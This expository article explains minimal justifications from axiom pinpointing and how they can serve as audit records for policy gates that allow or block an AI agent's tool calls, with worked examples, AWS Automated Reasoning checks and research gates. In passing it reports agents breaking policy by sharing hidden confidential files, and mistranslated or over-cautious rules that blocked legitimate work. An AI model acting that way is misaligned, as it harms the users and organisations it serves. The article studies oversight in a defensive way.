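# Minimal justifications as auditable explanations of AI decisions under a written policy

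## What a minimal justification is

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that acts by calling tools to do things such as send an e-mail or query a database. Some organisations put a second program, called a policy gate, between the agent and its tools. The gate compares each proposed action with a written policy and then allows or blocks it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a gate that allows each tool call, blocks it, or requires a human to approve it. For each call, the gate stores an audit event with the call's input, the result of every rule and the version of the policy.

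Suppose an agent asks to send a file to someone outside the company, and the gate blocks the request. Months later, an auditor opens the audit event, which records every rule and fact the gate had, including the contents of the file and the day of the week. The auditor wants to know which of them were enough to force the refusal. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same case, a blocked transfer to an external domain, and argue that a good log entry would cite only the facts that forced the decision.

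A minimal justification is one exact way of meeting that demand. It is a set of rules and facts from which the decision follows. If any one of them is removed, the decision no longer follows from the rest. The idea predates AI agents and comes from debugging large medical vocabularies, where it was used for a rather different purpose.

### An example policy and a refused request

A small invented policy is enough to show how the idea works. It has five rules:

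- **r1:** If a file contains customer data and goes to an external recipient, block it.
- **r2:** A recipient whose domain is not approved is external.
- **r3:** If a file contains credentials, such as passwords, and goes to an external recipient, block it.
- **r4:** An invoice contains customer data, and the company must keep it for seven years.
- **r5:** If a file is confidential and its sender is a contractor, block it.

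The refused request, Case A, comes with six facts:

- **f1:** The file is an invoice.
- **f2:** The recipient's domain is not approved.
- **f3:** The sender is a contractor.
- **f4:** The file is confidential.
- **f5:** It is Tuesday.
- **f6:** The file contains credentials.

Each of these eleven lines is a *statement*, which is one rule of the policy or one fact of the case in a form that a program can reason with. The English here stands in for that form. Ontology researchers call a statement an axiom. A set of statements *entails* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation, however odd, in which all the statements are true. The conclusion is then an *entailment* of the set. For example, r4 and f1 together entail that the file contains customer data, but r1 alone entails nothing about this file. A *reasoner* is a program that decides whether a given set of statements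 entails a given conclusion. In Case A, the conclusion of interest is that the policy blocks the request.

The definition below also assumes that the reasoning is *monotonic*, meaning that adding statements never removes a conclusion. Given r5, f3 and f4, the policy blocks the request, and no further fact about the recipient, the hour or the contractor's good record can unblock it. Many real policies are not monotonic. For example, a rule containing "unless a manager has approved" allows a single new fact to reverse a refusal. Such rules need separate treatment.

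Now let O be a finite set of statements and c a conclusion that O entails, written O ⊨ c. A *justification* for c is a subset J of O such that

J ⊨ c, and J′ ⊭ c for every proper subset J′ of J.

*Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies* (Koopmann) defines minimal justifications for ontologies. *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020) states the same definition for any language with monotonic entailment, including propositional logic and databases, so it also applies to policy rules.

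The second condition can be checked by removing each member of J in turn and confirming that the remaining statements do not entail c. This is enough because every proper subset of J is contained in a set formed by removing one member, and by monotonicity, if the smaller set entailed c, the larger one would too. A set of five statements therefore needs only five checks, although it has 31 proper subsets.

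Case A has three justifications:

- **J1 = {r1, r2, r4, f1, f2}.** The file is an invoice, so it contains customer data. The recipient's domain is not approved, so the recipient is external. r1 blocks customer data on its way to an external recipient.
- **J2 = {r5, f3, f4}.** The sender is a contractor and the file is confidential, which is all that r5 requires.
- **J3 = {r2, r3, f2, f6}.** The recipient is external, as in J1, and the file contains credentials, so r3 applies.

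Without r4, nothing in J1 connects the invoice with customer data, and without f2, nothing makes the recipient external. The other members are also needed. There is no fourth justification, because only r1, r3 and r5 can block anything, and each applies in only one way on these facts. Tuesday appears in none of the three. The full set of eleven statements entails the refusal, but it is not minimal, so it is not a justification. The same is true of J2 with f5 added.

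### Where the idea comes from

In computer science, an ontology is a set of formal statements that define the terms of a field and relate them to one another. In *Non-Standard Reasoning Services for the Debugging of Description Logic Terminologies*, Schlobach and Cornet (2003) built tools to locate logical contradictions during the development of a medical terminology called DICE. They named the task *axiom pinpointing*, which now means finding one or all of the justifications of an entailment. Baader and Hollunder had proposed the method almost a decade earlier, in work on default rules, as Peñaloza recounts in *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*.

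The field's standard example is an error in SNOMED CT, a very large clinical vocabulary from which a reasoner could once derive that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, looked for the cause in the January 2005 release, which had 379,704 statements (Koopmann gives around 300,000 and Peñaloza around 500,000). They found that the error had exactly one justification, consisting of six statements.

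Baader and Suntisrivaraporn also give a miniature version, which needs only four statements. The vocabulary had three terms for each body part: one for the entire part, one for its proper parts, and a "structure" term that covered both. In plain English the four statements are roughly these:

1. An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is the finger structure.
2. Whatever belongs to the finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
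3. Whatever is a proper part of the hand belongs to the hand structure.
4. Any amputation whose site is the hand structure is an amputation of the hand.

Together, the lines imply that anyone who loses a finger has lost a hand, though no single line looks absurd. The same pattern gives a sensible result if "injury" replaces "amputation", since an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. The fault is in the first and fourth lines. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues explain that a definition of amputation has to refer to the entire finger or the entire hand, and that linking it to the structure term produces this sort of error.

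A person can see all this in four or six lines, but would almost certainly never see it in 379,704. The justification for the amputation error was not unusually short. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn computed justifications for a sample of 27,477 SNOMED CT entailments, and 78% of the justifications had ten members or fewer.

The conclusion in this famous case is false. A justification in the technical sense shows only that the conclusion follows from the statements, whereas in ordinary speech a justified decision is right, or at least defensible. Ontology engineers wanted justifications because some conclusions that followed from the statements were wrong. The same holds for a policy. If r4 is mistaken and this invoice contains no customer data, J1 is still a valid justification, even though it rests on a false statement.

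Other fields arrived at the same idea under other names. Ontology researchers also use the term *MinA*, for minimal axiom set, and database researchers speak of causes. Researchers in satisfiability, which asks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, use the related term *minimal unsatisfiable subset* for a set of statements that contradict one another but would no longer do so if any one were removed. In J2, for example, if we add to r5, f3 and f4 the claim that the policy does not block the request, the four statements contradict one another, and removing any one of them ends the contradiction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) relies on this correspondence to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses it in a related way for public benefits. When the stated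 explanation of an eligibility decision contradicts the law, the system extracts a minimal conflicting set and traces it to the legal provisions involved.

### What "minimal" does not mean

J1 has five members, J2 has three and J3 has four. All three are minimal, which means that if any member is removed, the remaining ones no longer justify the decision. A minimal justification can still be longer than another justification. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses "minimum-size" for a justification when no other is shorter. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because some researchers keep only the shortest set. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), for instance, builds its test questions on the justification with the fewest statements, citing simplicity.

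Keeping only the shortest justification is reasonable for a dataset but less suitable for an audit record, because a justification's length is a poor guide to its importance. The shortest justification of Case A mentions a contractor and a confidential file, but omits that the file held credentials and was on its way to an unapproved domain, which a security officer would probably want to know first. Finding a shortest justification is also harder than finding an arbitrary one. *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn, 2007) proves, for one simple ontology language, that a program can find some justification in polynomial time, but that deciding whether one exists within a given size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large input.

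A minimal justification can contain irrelevant words, because it includes each statement either whole or not at all. J1 includes all of r4, for example, even though the second half, about keeping invoices for seven years, has nothing to do with the refusal.

### Rules and facts together, or facts alone

A justification is minimal in its rules and facts together. One can also hold the policy fixed and minimise only the facts, which gives a *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of case facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but no longer does so if any fact is removed from it. Arunkumar and colleagues define it by treating the policy as a function g that returns a decision for every possible request. For a request x, a set S of its features is sufficient if g(x′) = g(x) for every request x′ that agrees with x on S, and minimal if no proper subset of S is also sufficient.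 Case A has three minimal sufficient reasons: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and {f2, f6}. In the test policy of Arunkumar and colleagues, which has ten features and 124,416 possible requests, 52% of the requests also have more than one.

In Case A, the minimal sufficient reasons are the three justifications with the rules removed. The two notions are also formally related. Baader and colleagues divide the statements into a static part, which is always present, and a refutable part, from which they draw the minimal sets. If the static part is empty, the minimal sets are ordinary justifications. If the static part holds the whole policy and the refutable part holds the facts, then for simple rules like r1 to r5 the minimal sets are the minimal sufficient reasons.

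Crossing out the rules in a justification always leaves a set of facts that is sufficient under the full policy, but that set may not be minimal. Suppose the company adds a sixth rule, which blocks any file whose sender is a contractor. J2 is still a justification, because r5, f3 and f4 entail the refusal and none of the three can be removed. But {f3, f4} is no longer a minimal sufficient reason, because under the new rule f3 alone is enough for a refusal.

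Minimal sufficient reasons apply more widely, since they require only something that returns decisions, with no written rules. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, call them sufficient reasons, note the older names "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation", and illustrate them with a classifier that identifies patients susceptible to a disease. It classifies Susan, who is 55 or over, has blood type A and is overweight, as susceptible. Her age and blood type suffice for that decision, and so do her age and weight. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, applies the same notion to refusals under actual rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid.

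An auditor, though, needs the rules as well as the facts. The set {f1, f2} consists only of an invoice and an unapproved domain. It doesn't show that the refusal depended on the claim in r4 that invoices contain customer data, or on how r2 defines "external". If someone formalized r4 incorrectly, a reader could see the mistake in J1 but not in {f1, f2}. An audit record should therefore contain the full justification, even where a letter to the person refused might reasonably give only the facts.

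Anyone with J2 and a reasoner can confirm that the policy, as these statements express it, supports the refusal on these facts, without having to trust the agent or the company. But by definition, the justifications depend only on the statements and the conclusion, so they stay the same however the system reached its decision. The gate that Arunkumar and colleagues built goes through its rules in order and stops at the first match. If a gate of that kind had r5 at the top of its list, it would block Case A without reaching the rule about credentials, and J3 would still be correct. J3 would also be correct if there were no gate and a language model had refused the request because it vaguely resembled something in its training data. A justification proves that the policy supports the decision, but more is needed to explain why the system made it.

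## Turning a written policy and a case into checkable statements

Case A was easy to reason about because its rules and facts were already a list of eleven statements. A company's real policy is a prose document, and a real request is a tool call preceded by a conversation. Both must be converted into formal statements before a reasoner can use them. This conversion is the *translation step*, and language models now do much of it.

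A justification can cite only the statements that the translation step produced, at the level of detail in which it produced them. Suppose the translator overlooks the sentence about credentials, so r3 never becomes a statement. The gate would still block Case A, because J1 and J2 are intact, so checking the decision on this request would not expose the mistake. But J3 would be missing, and an auditor who works from the statements would not learn that the company has a rule about passwords. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean to verify the checks on an agent's tool calls, cites work by Singh and colleagues on detecting wrong translations that leave the verdict unchanged.

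*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation is correct when the text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. The paper adds that nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. The criterion is also slightly too weak for explanations. Suppose again that the company has a rule blocking every file whose sender is a contractor. Then r5 makes no difference to any decision, so a translation could omit it and still meet the criterion, but J2 would no longer exist. A translation meant for explanations therefore has to match the policy's individual rules as well as its decisions.

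In practice people settle for partial checks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a policy gate whose rules are written in the database language Datalog. They warn that a language model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They therefore check whether every requirement in the text has at least one rule and whether every rule is based on a requirement in the text. The first check would catch the loss of r3.

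### One duty per statement, with its source attached

If the translator splits r4 into one statement about customer data and another about keeping invoices, J1 cites only the first. The two conditions in r1, however, have to stay together, because a rule against customer data and a separate rule against external recipients would each block far too much. To decide whether to split a rule, the translator can check whether the company could repeal one half and leave the other in force.

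The text of a policy doesn't always show how to divide it into statements. "Block credentials and customer data sent to external recipients" could forbid sending credentials to anyone, or only to external recipients. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, calls this coordination ambiguity. The translator has to choose a reading, and a justification will then contain that reading with no sign of the other.

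For that reason, each statement needs a link to the sentence it came from. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, store the policy's exact wording inside every rule, and their gate returns it to the agent with each refusal. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generated rules for a medical-records agent from a written policy and from the program code of an existing tool server, and labelled each rule with its source. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired in their tests, 14 came from the code, but the names of all 14 begin with what looks like a policy section number. Without the labels, an auditor could search section 5.9 of the policy for a requirement that its text alone doesn't contain.

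### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a translation step as a product called Automated Reasoning checks. It checks a language model's answers, not its tool calls, against a customer's policy, but the method is the same. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements research by Bayless and colleagues in which a language model writes each rule both formally and in plain language.

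AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works. The customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system extracts variables and rules. A typical rule is

isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave,

which makes a full-time employee with more than twelve months' service eligible for parental leave. When a user asks a question and a model answers it, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises (the facts given) and claims (what the answer asserts). From "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months" they should get isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are logically equivalent, and the customer sets the minimum share. Agreement is useful evidence of a correct translation, though several models can make the same mistake.

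A solver then takes over. It is an SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories"), a reasoner that handles arithmetic as well as logic. AWS calls this second step mathematically sound and advises customers who get a strange result from good rules to suspect the translation. Each result, or finding, has a type that determines its contents:

| Result | Meaning | Contents besides the translation |
|---|---|---|
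| VALID | The rules and premises entail the claim | supportingRules, and a scenario in which the claim is true |
| INVALID | The claim conflicts with the rules | contradictingRules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on further conditions | One scenario in which it is true and one in which it is false |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with the rules or one another, or the rules themselves conflict | contradictingRules |
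| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagreed too much about the meaning | Up to two competing readings, with scenarios that show how they differ |

There are two further types, for input that is too complex and for input with parts that the system couldn't translate.

The translation depends heavily on the choice of variables. AWS calls their descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to convert two years into 24 months. A variable's type matters too. If a customer defines one variable whose value is either VETERAN or TEACHER, a person who is both produces a contradiction. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail every conclusion, so a reasoner could find one justification for refusing that person's request and another for granting it. The IMPOSSIBLE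 result exists partly to prevent this.

The parental-leave rule has a subtler problem. It makes some employees eligible, but it doesn't make anyone ineligible. If someone with six months' service asks for leave and the model refuses, the refusal doesn't follow from the rule, and it has no justification. Whoever wrote the handbook probably meant that *only* employees with more than twelve months qualify, and the translator has to add that. (Datalog handles the matter differently, by treating whatever it can't derive as false, which brings in the problems of defaults and exceptions.)

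The supportingRules field comes close to a minimal justification. AWS defines it as the policy rules that prove the claims correct and recommends logging it for audit. But AWS doesn't promise on the concepts page that the set is minimal, and the field contains only rules. To get a minimal justification, one has to add the translated premises and then check whether any rule or premise is unnecessary.

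One of the product's examples is a student who wants to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim can come out VALID. The justification would consist of the rule that a doctor's note excuses lateness and the fact that the student has one. It is correct and minimal, but it omits that the note is fake, which should have decided the case. AWS expects the finding to list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise and tells customers to treat such entries as a warning. A record that keeps the supporting rules but discards the untranslated premises would lose that warning.

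AWS's fidelity report for a policy breaks the source document into numbered statements and scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*, it can also list the sentences that support each rule, explain how they support it, and give the rule its own accuracy score with reasons. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), which announces these links to the source, also cites "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That figure measures verdicts, and a correct verdict can rest on the wrong rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces a newer process that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests, but passing shows only that the policy is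 right on the cases tested.

A person still has to read the rules, and people do this poorly without help. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied people reviewing changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when reviewers had a readable summary of the requests the policy would allow. A language model simplified each summary, and the tool discarded any simplification that differed too much from the formally derived version. Reviewers of a translated policy probably need a similar summary alongside the rules, since the effect of a rule is hard to see from its text.

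### Where the facts of a case come from

The student mentioned that the note was fake, but in many workplaces the deciding fact is missing from the model's input. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. The assistant shares all of them, including the "Team Reference Sheet", which is a headcount plan that HR put there temporarily and that only HR and management may see.

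Wu and Gong call this a *policy-invisible violation*. The user asked for the action and it suits the conversation, but it breaks a rule that depends on facts missing from the tools' output. In other examples, the recipient has left the company, or a summary for an outside partner draws on a confidential report the agent read earlier in the session. The researchers wrote 60 such cases and 60 safe ones and ran five models on them. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. These results show that a capable model can't make up for a missing fact, but not how often such violations happen in real offices, because the researchers deliberately hid the deciding facts. A separate checker with access to the organisation's records about people and documents judged 93.0% of the runs correctly, against 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content.

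In Case A, f4 is a fact of this kind. A file's contents may not show that the company classes it as confidential. If the classification is stored only in a records database that the gate can't read, the gate can't construct J2. If J2 was the only reason to refuse, the gate releases the file, and the record of the decision shows no sign of a mistake.

Facts also differ in how much trust they deserve. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how a system obtains them. A program can compute some directly from structured data, such as whether the recipient's domain is on the approved list (f2). A language model has to extract others from text, and in *ActGov* it must choose from a fixed set of values. The system then derives further facts from these by logic. Determining whether a file is an invoice (f1) may well require a model, so J1 could depend on a model's reading even though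 the rest of it is mechanical.

Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts from tool results and the user's own words, but never from the agent's claims. If the agent writes that the user has approved a refund, the gate doesn't count this as approval unless the user actually gave it. Each approval covers only one change, so a second attempt needs new approval. The user's words can show what the user wants, but they are weak evidence for facts such as a customer's fare class, which the airline can look up. The hand-written gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) therefore check such facts in the airline's database.

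Extraction can be very reliable when the input is structured. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, used a small language model to extract the values their checks needed from tool calls and tool results, and found no errors in 14,600 tool calls. Extraction from free text is harder. In both cases, a fact such as "the user has approved" should be recorded with its source, so that an auditor can tell whether the user typed it or a model inferred it.

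### How often translated rules are wrong

Few researchers have counted the errors in translated policies. Yu and colleagues counted those made by NOMOS, a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. They tested it on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests.

NOMOS works in four passes. PARSE splits the policy into clauses. EXTRACT, the only pass that uses a language model, proposes rules for each clause and runs five times. RESOLVE compares every proposed rule with the list of available tools and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote then removes rules that appeared in too few of the runs. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection. The model must take each rule's condition from a fixed list that people prepare beforehand, with 34 conditions across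 three domains. A clause whose condition isn't on the list can't become a proper rule.

The most striking defect came from the retail policy's requirement that the agent authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have logged in. An airline rule required the user's confirmation before eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so even checking a flight's status would have needed approval. Other rules checked an input that the tool doesn't take, or required a login in the airline system, which has no login tool.

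Only 10 of 79 proposed rules were kept for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail, mostly because five runs propose many of the same rules and the duplicates were merged (42 for the airline and 45 for retail). Defects affected 29 of the airline proposals (37%) and 7 of the retail ones (13%). When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work at all. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes.

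These checks find rules that can't function, but they don't detect a working rule that misstates the policy. In a telecom policy used during development, one clause required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule against sending the request while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send it. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old transcripts of an agent without a gate. In runs where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that restores a suspended phone line, and it refused none of 44 calls there.

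If the reversed rule had gone live, each of those refusals would have had a logically valid justification, consisting of the rule and the fact that a bill was overdue. A person could have spotted the mistake immediately, but only by comparing the rule with the original clause.

Compiled rules still greatly reduced violations. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the gate was not graded by its own. Among calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The starting figures depend partly on interpretation. If one "yes" from the user may cover a whole batch of announced changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. With the gate, the airline agent also made only a third as many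 changes, though it completed no fewer tasks.

In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved one of two clauses that the compiler had missed, one about where refunds go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. The gate therefore had no rule to check these actions against, and nobody could have found the missing clauses by studying its decisions one at a time.

Hand-written rules can have the same problem. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule and the hand-written rule used to check it both blocked cabin changes, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error. Reddy and colleagues audited their own hand-written gates and found that one was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time.

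### Cedar, Datalog, solvers and Lean

The choice of formal language affects what a statement can express and what software can check about it. Cedar, the authorisation language that Mondl and colleagues chose, is fairly readable, and its tools detect contradictory rules and rules with no effect. They used it on a medical policy of 88 rules and automatically covered more of the policy than earlier researchers, who had coded only 23 rules by hand. But Cedar does not keep a record of earlier actions, so a rule about the order of events needs another program to supply the history as facts. Datalog suits chains of dependence. The rules of Palumbo and colleagues can trace an e-mail back through any number of steps to a secret file, and evaluation always ends with a single answer. Solver constraints of the kind AWS uses suit thresholds such as tenureMonths > 12, and the solver can supply a scenario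 in which a claim fails. Lean is the most expressive of the four but also the most demanding to use. Bhat and colleagues have a language model write a formal specification, a program that checks it, and a proof that the two agree, so that a person has to review only the specification. On telecom tasks, agents with these automatically generated checkers scored 83.8%, against 87.7% with checkers that people had validated and 32.2% with none. In all four languages, whether the formal rules match the English is still a matter of judgement.

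### Vague terms

Some policy terms, such as "harmful" requests or "reasonable" care, cannot be turned into a condition that everyone accepts. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formally verified law to train legal AI, cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. The paper acknowledges that there may be no uniquely correct formalisation in such cases, and it suggests that deadlines and eligibility rules are more promising to formalise.

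Reasonable people also disagree about where a vague term applies. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives the example of "normal wear and tear", which a landlord and a tenant will understand very differently, each with a defensible reading. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators sometimes use vague words like "reasonable" and "fair" deliberately, to leave discretion to the courts, and argues that nobody can break such terms down into well-defined factors.

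Vagueness differs from a plain gap in the text, which the company can fill once someone notices it. Bhat and colleagues used recorded runs to discover such a gap in a telecom policy, which allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB although the tasks required exactly 2 GB. They could fix it with a more precise rule.

Suppose the company's policy also says, "Block any request that could cause unreasonable harm to a customer." The translator could replace "unreasonable harm" with a threshold, such as exposing more than 100 customers' records. A reasoner can check that threshold, and a justification that cites it is informative. But the number is new policy, so someone with authority to make policy should approve it.

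Alternatively, the translator could keep "could cause unreasonable harm" as a variable and let a person or a language model set it for each request. Palumbo and colleagues allow this in FORGE, where a rule may call a classifier. The justification for a refusal then consists of the rule and the fact that this request could cause unreasonable harm. It is minimal and valid, but the reader learns almost nothing from it, because the person or model made the real decision when setting the variable. At most, a record can show who or what made that judgement, and on what evidence.

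Bhat and colleagues had to translate vague instructions, such as one to avoid "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information", into automatic checks. Their checks erred on the side of caution, and the agent became less helpful on some tasks that it could have completed safely. Reddy and colleagues restrict their gates to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current data, and leave the vague rules to the agent.

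It is better to formalise the clear cases for a policy gate and send the doubtful ones to a person. For instance, the company might decide that sending a customer's password outside the company always counts as unreasonable harm, and write that as a separate statement, labelled as its interpretation of the vaguer rule. Someone could then check and dispute the justification for a refusal based on that statement.

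## Finding one justification

Once the policy and the case are written as formal statements, a program can find a justification using only a reasoner that answers yes or no. The simplest method tests the statements one at a time and keeps only those needed to reach the conclusion.

### The deletion algorithm

Let S be the full set of statements, which entails the conclusion c. The algorithm then works as follows:

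1. Take the next untested statement, s.
2. Ask the reasoner whether S without s still entails c.
3. If it does, delete s from S for good. If it doesn't, keep s.
4. After testing every statement once, return what is left of S.

The result entails c, because the algorithm deletes a statement only when c still follows without it. The result is also minimal, even though the algorithm never rechecks a statement it has kept. Glimm and Kazakov prove in *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics* that a later deletion can't make a kept statement unnecessary. Suppose that some proper subset J′ of the result J also entails c. Then J has a member s that J′ lacks. When the algorithm tested s, S still contained all of J, so S without s contained all of J′. By monotonicity, S without s entailed c, so the algorithm must have deleted s, which contradicts s being in J.

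The only property of logic the proof uses is monotonicity. In *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, Rodler (2020) describes the general problem as finding a minimal set with some property that a set keeps when members are added. Sufficiency for a decision is such a property, so the same algorithm finds minimal sufficient reasons. The program holds the policy fixed and tests only the facts. In Case A, testing f1 to f6 in order takes six checks and returns {f3, f4}.

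### The effect of deletion order

The table shows two runs on all eleven statements of Case A. The first tests the rules and then the facts, and the second goes through the same list backwards.

| Check | First run | Outcome | Second run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | delete | f6 | delete |
| 2 | r2 | delete | f5 | delete |
| 3 | r3 | delete | f4 | delete |
| 4 | r4 | delete | f3 | delete |
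| 5 | r5 | keep | f2 | keep |
| 6 | f1 | delete | f1 | keep |
| 7 | f2 | delete | r5 | delete |
| 8 | f3 | keep | r4 | keep |
| 9 | f4 | keep | r3 | delete |
| 10 | f5 | delete | r2 | keep |
| 11 | f6 | delete | r1 | keep |
| Result | | J2 | | J1 |

Both runs take eleven checks. In the first, the algorithm can delete r1 because J2 and J3 still support the refusal. Deleting r2 then eliminates J3, leaving only J2, so r5, f3 and f4 have to stay. In the second, deleting f6 eliminates J3 and deleting f4 eliminates J2, leaving J1. Each deletion eliminates every justification that contains the deleted statement, and the algorithm returns the one that remains.

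For any justification, there is a testing order that produces it, as Glimm and Kazakov ask their students to prove. Testing the justification's members last is enough. To get J3, for instance, a program can test f1 and f3 first, which eliminates J1 and J2.

The order may be arbitrary, such as the order of paragraphs in the policy or the order in which a database returned the facts. Yet it determines whether the record of Case A mentions a contractor, an invoice or a leaked password. All three reasons are true, so a company could test an embarrassing rule first to keep it out of the record whenever another reason is available.

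A better approach is to choose the order deliberately and record it. If the company considers leaked credentials the most serious problem, it can test the other two blocking rules, r1 and r5, first. The algorithm will then report the credentials whenever they are a reason for the refusal. A record that doesn't depend on the order must include every justification, and computing them all can take far longer.

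### Fewer and cheaper checks

A computer can run eleven checks quickly, but the same algorithm would need 379,704 checks for the version of SNOMED CT with the amputation error. *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies* (Horridge, 2011) cites experiments by Suntisrivaraporn in which this simple method proved impractical on SNOMED. Faster methods either discard many statements with each check or start from a smaller set.

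*Divide and conquer* splits the set into two halves. If one half alone entails the conclusion, the program discards the other and continues with that half. If neither does, every justification has members in both halves. The program then reduces the first half while keeping the second fixed, and then reduces the second while keeping what remains of the first fixed. It repeats this within each half until single statements are left. Ulrich Junker introduced the idea in 2004 in the QuickXplain algorithm, and Horridge and Koopmann describe versions of it for ontologies.

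The saving is large when the justification is much smaller than the full set. Let n be the number of statements and k the number in the justification found. Every step of the procedure works on a piece that contributes at least one member to the justification, and steps at the same depth work on separate pieces, so there are at most k steps at each depth. Each step needs at most two checks, and repeated halving reaches single statements after at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels, so the procedure needs at most 2k⌈log₂ n⌉ checks. Finding the six statements behind the amputation error therefore takes at most 228 checks instead of 379,704.

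On small sets there may be no saving. Rodler's worked example has eight elements and takes nine tests, one more than deletion would. For Case A, the version Horridge gives takes 15 checks and returns J2 if the program rounds down when it halves an odd number of statements. If the program rounds up, it takes 13 checks and returns J3. The rounding convention can therefore determine whether the audit record mentions the password.

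Rodler reports that even professors who specialise in algorithms have trouble seeing why QuickXplain works. An auditor doesn't have to understand it to verify a justification. Whatever method produced the justification, verifying it takes only one check of the whole set and one check with each member removed in turn.

*Expand then contract* starts with a small set of statements and enlarges it until the conclusion follows. It first selects the statements that share terms with the conclusion, then those that share terms with the statements already selected, and so on. Case A's conclusion is about blocking, so the first round selects r1, r3 and r5. These rules mention customer data, external recipients, credentials, confidential files and contractors, so the second round adds r2, r4, f3, f4 and f6. These eight statements entail the refusal, so contraction begins. The set lacks f1 and f2, so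 J2 is the only justification it contains, and contraction returns J2 whatever order it goes through the statements in. The method is biased towards reasons that take few steps, though such reasons may suit a reader.

A *module* avoids that bias. It is a subset of the statements that is guaranteed to contain every justification of the conclusion, and a program can extract it quickly, mostly from the statements' form and vocabulary. In SNOMED, according to Horridge, one kind of module averages about 53 statements out of more than 380,000. Even plain deletion is practical on a set that small. A module for Case A could omit only f5, the fact that it is Tuesday, because each of the other ten statements belongs to at least one justification.

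### Black-box and glass-box methods

All of these are *black-box* methods, which can use a reasoner without looking inside it. *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing* (Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2018) defines them as methods that repeatedly call an unmodified decision procedure. A *glass-box* method instead modifies the reasoner to keep track of the statements it uses.

In Case A, such a reasoner might apply r2 to f2, conclude that the recipient is external, and label that conclusion {r2, f2}. It would also conclude from r4 and f1 that the file contains customer data, and label that conclusion {r4, f1}. It would then apply r1 to both conclusions and label the resulting refusal {r1, r2, r4, f1, f2}, which is J1, so it would find a justification in a single check.

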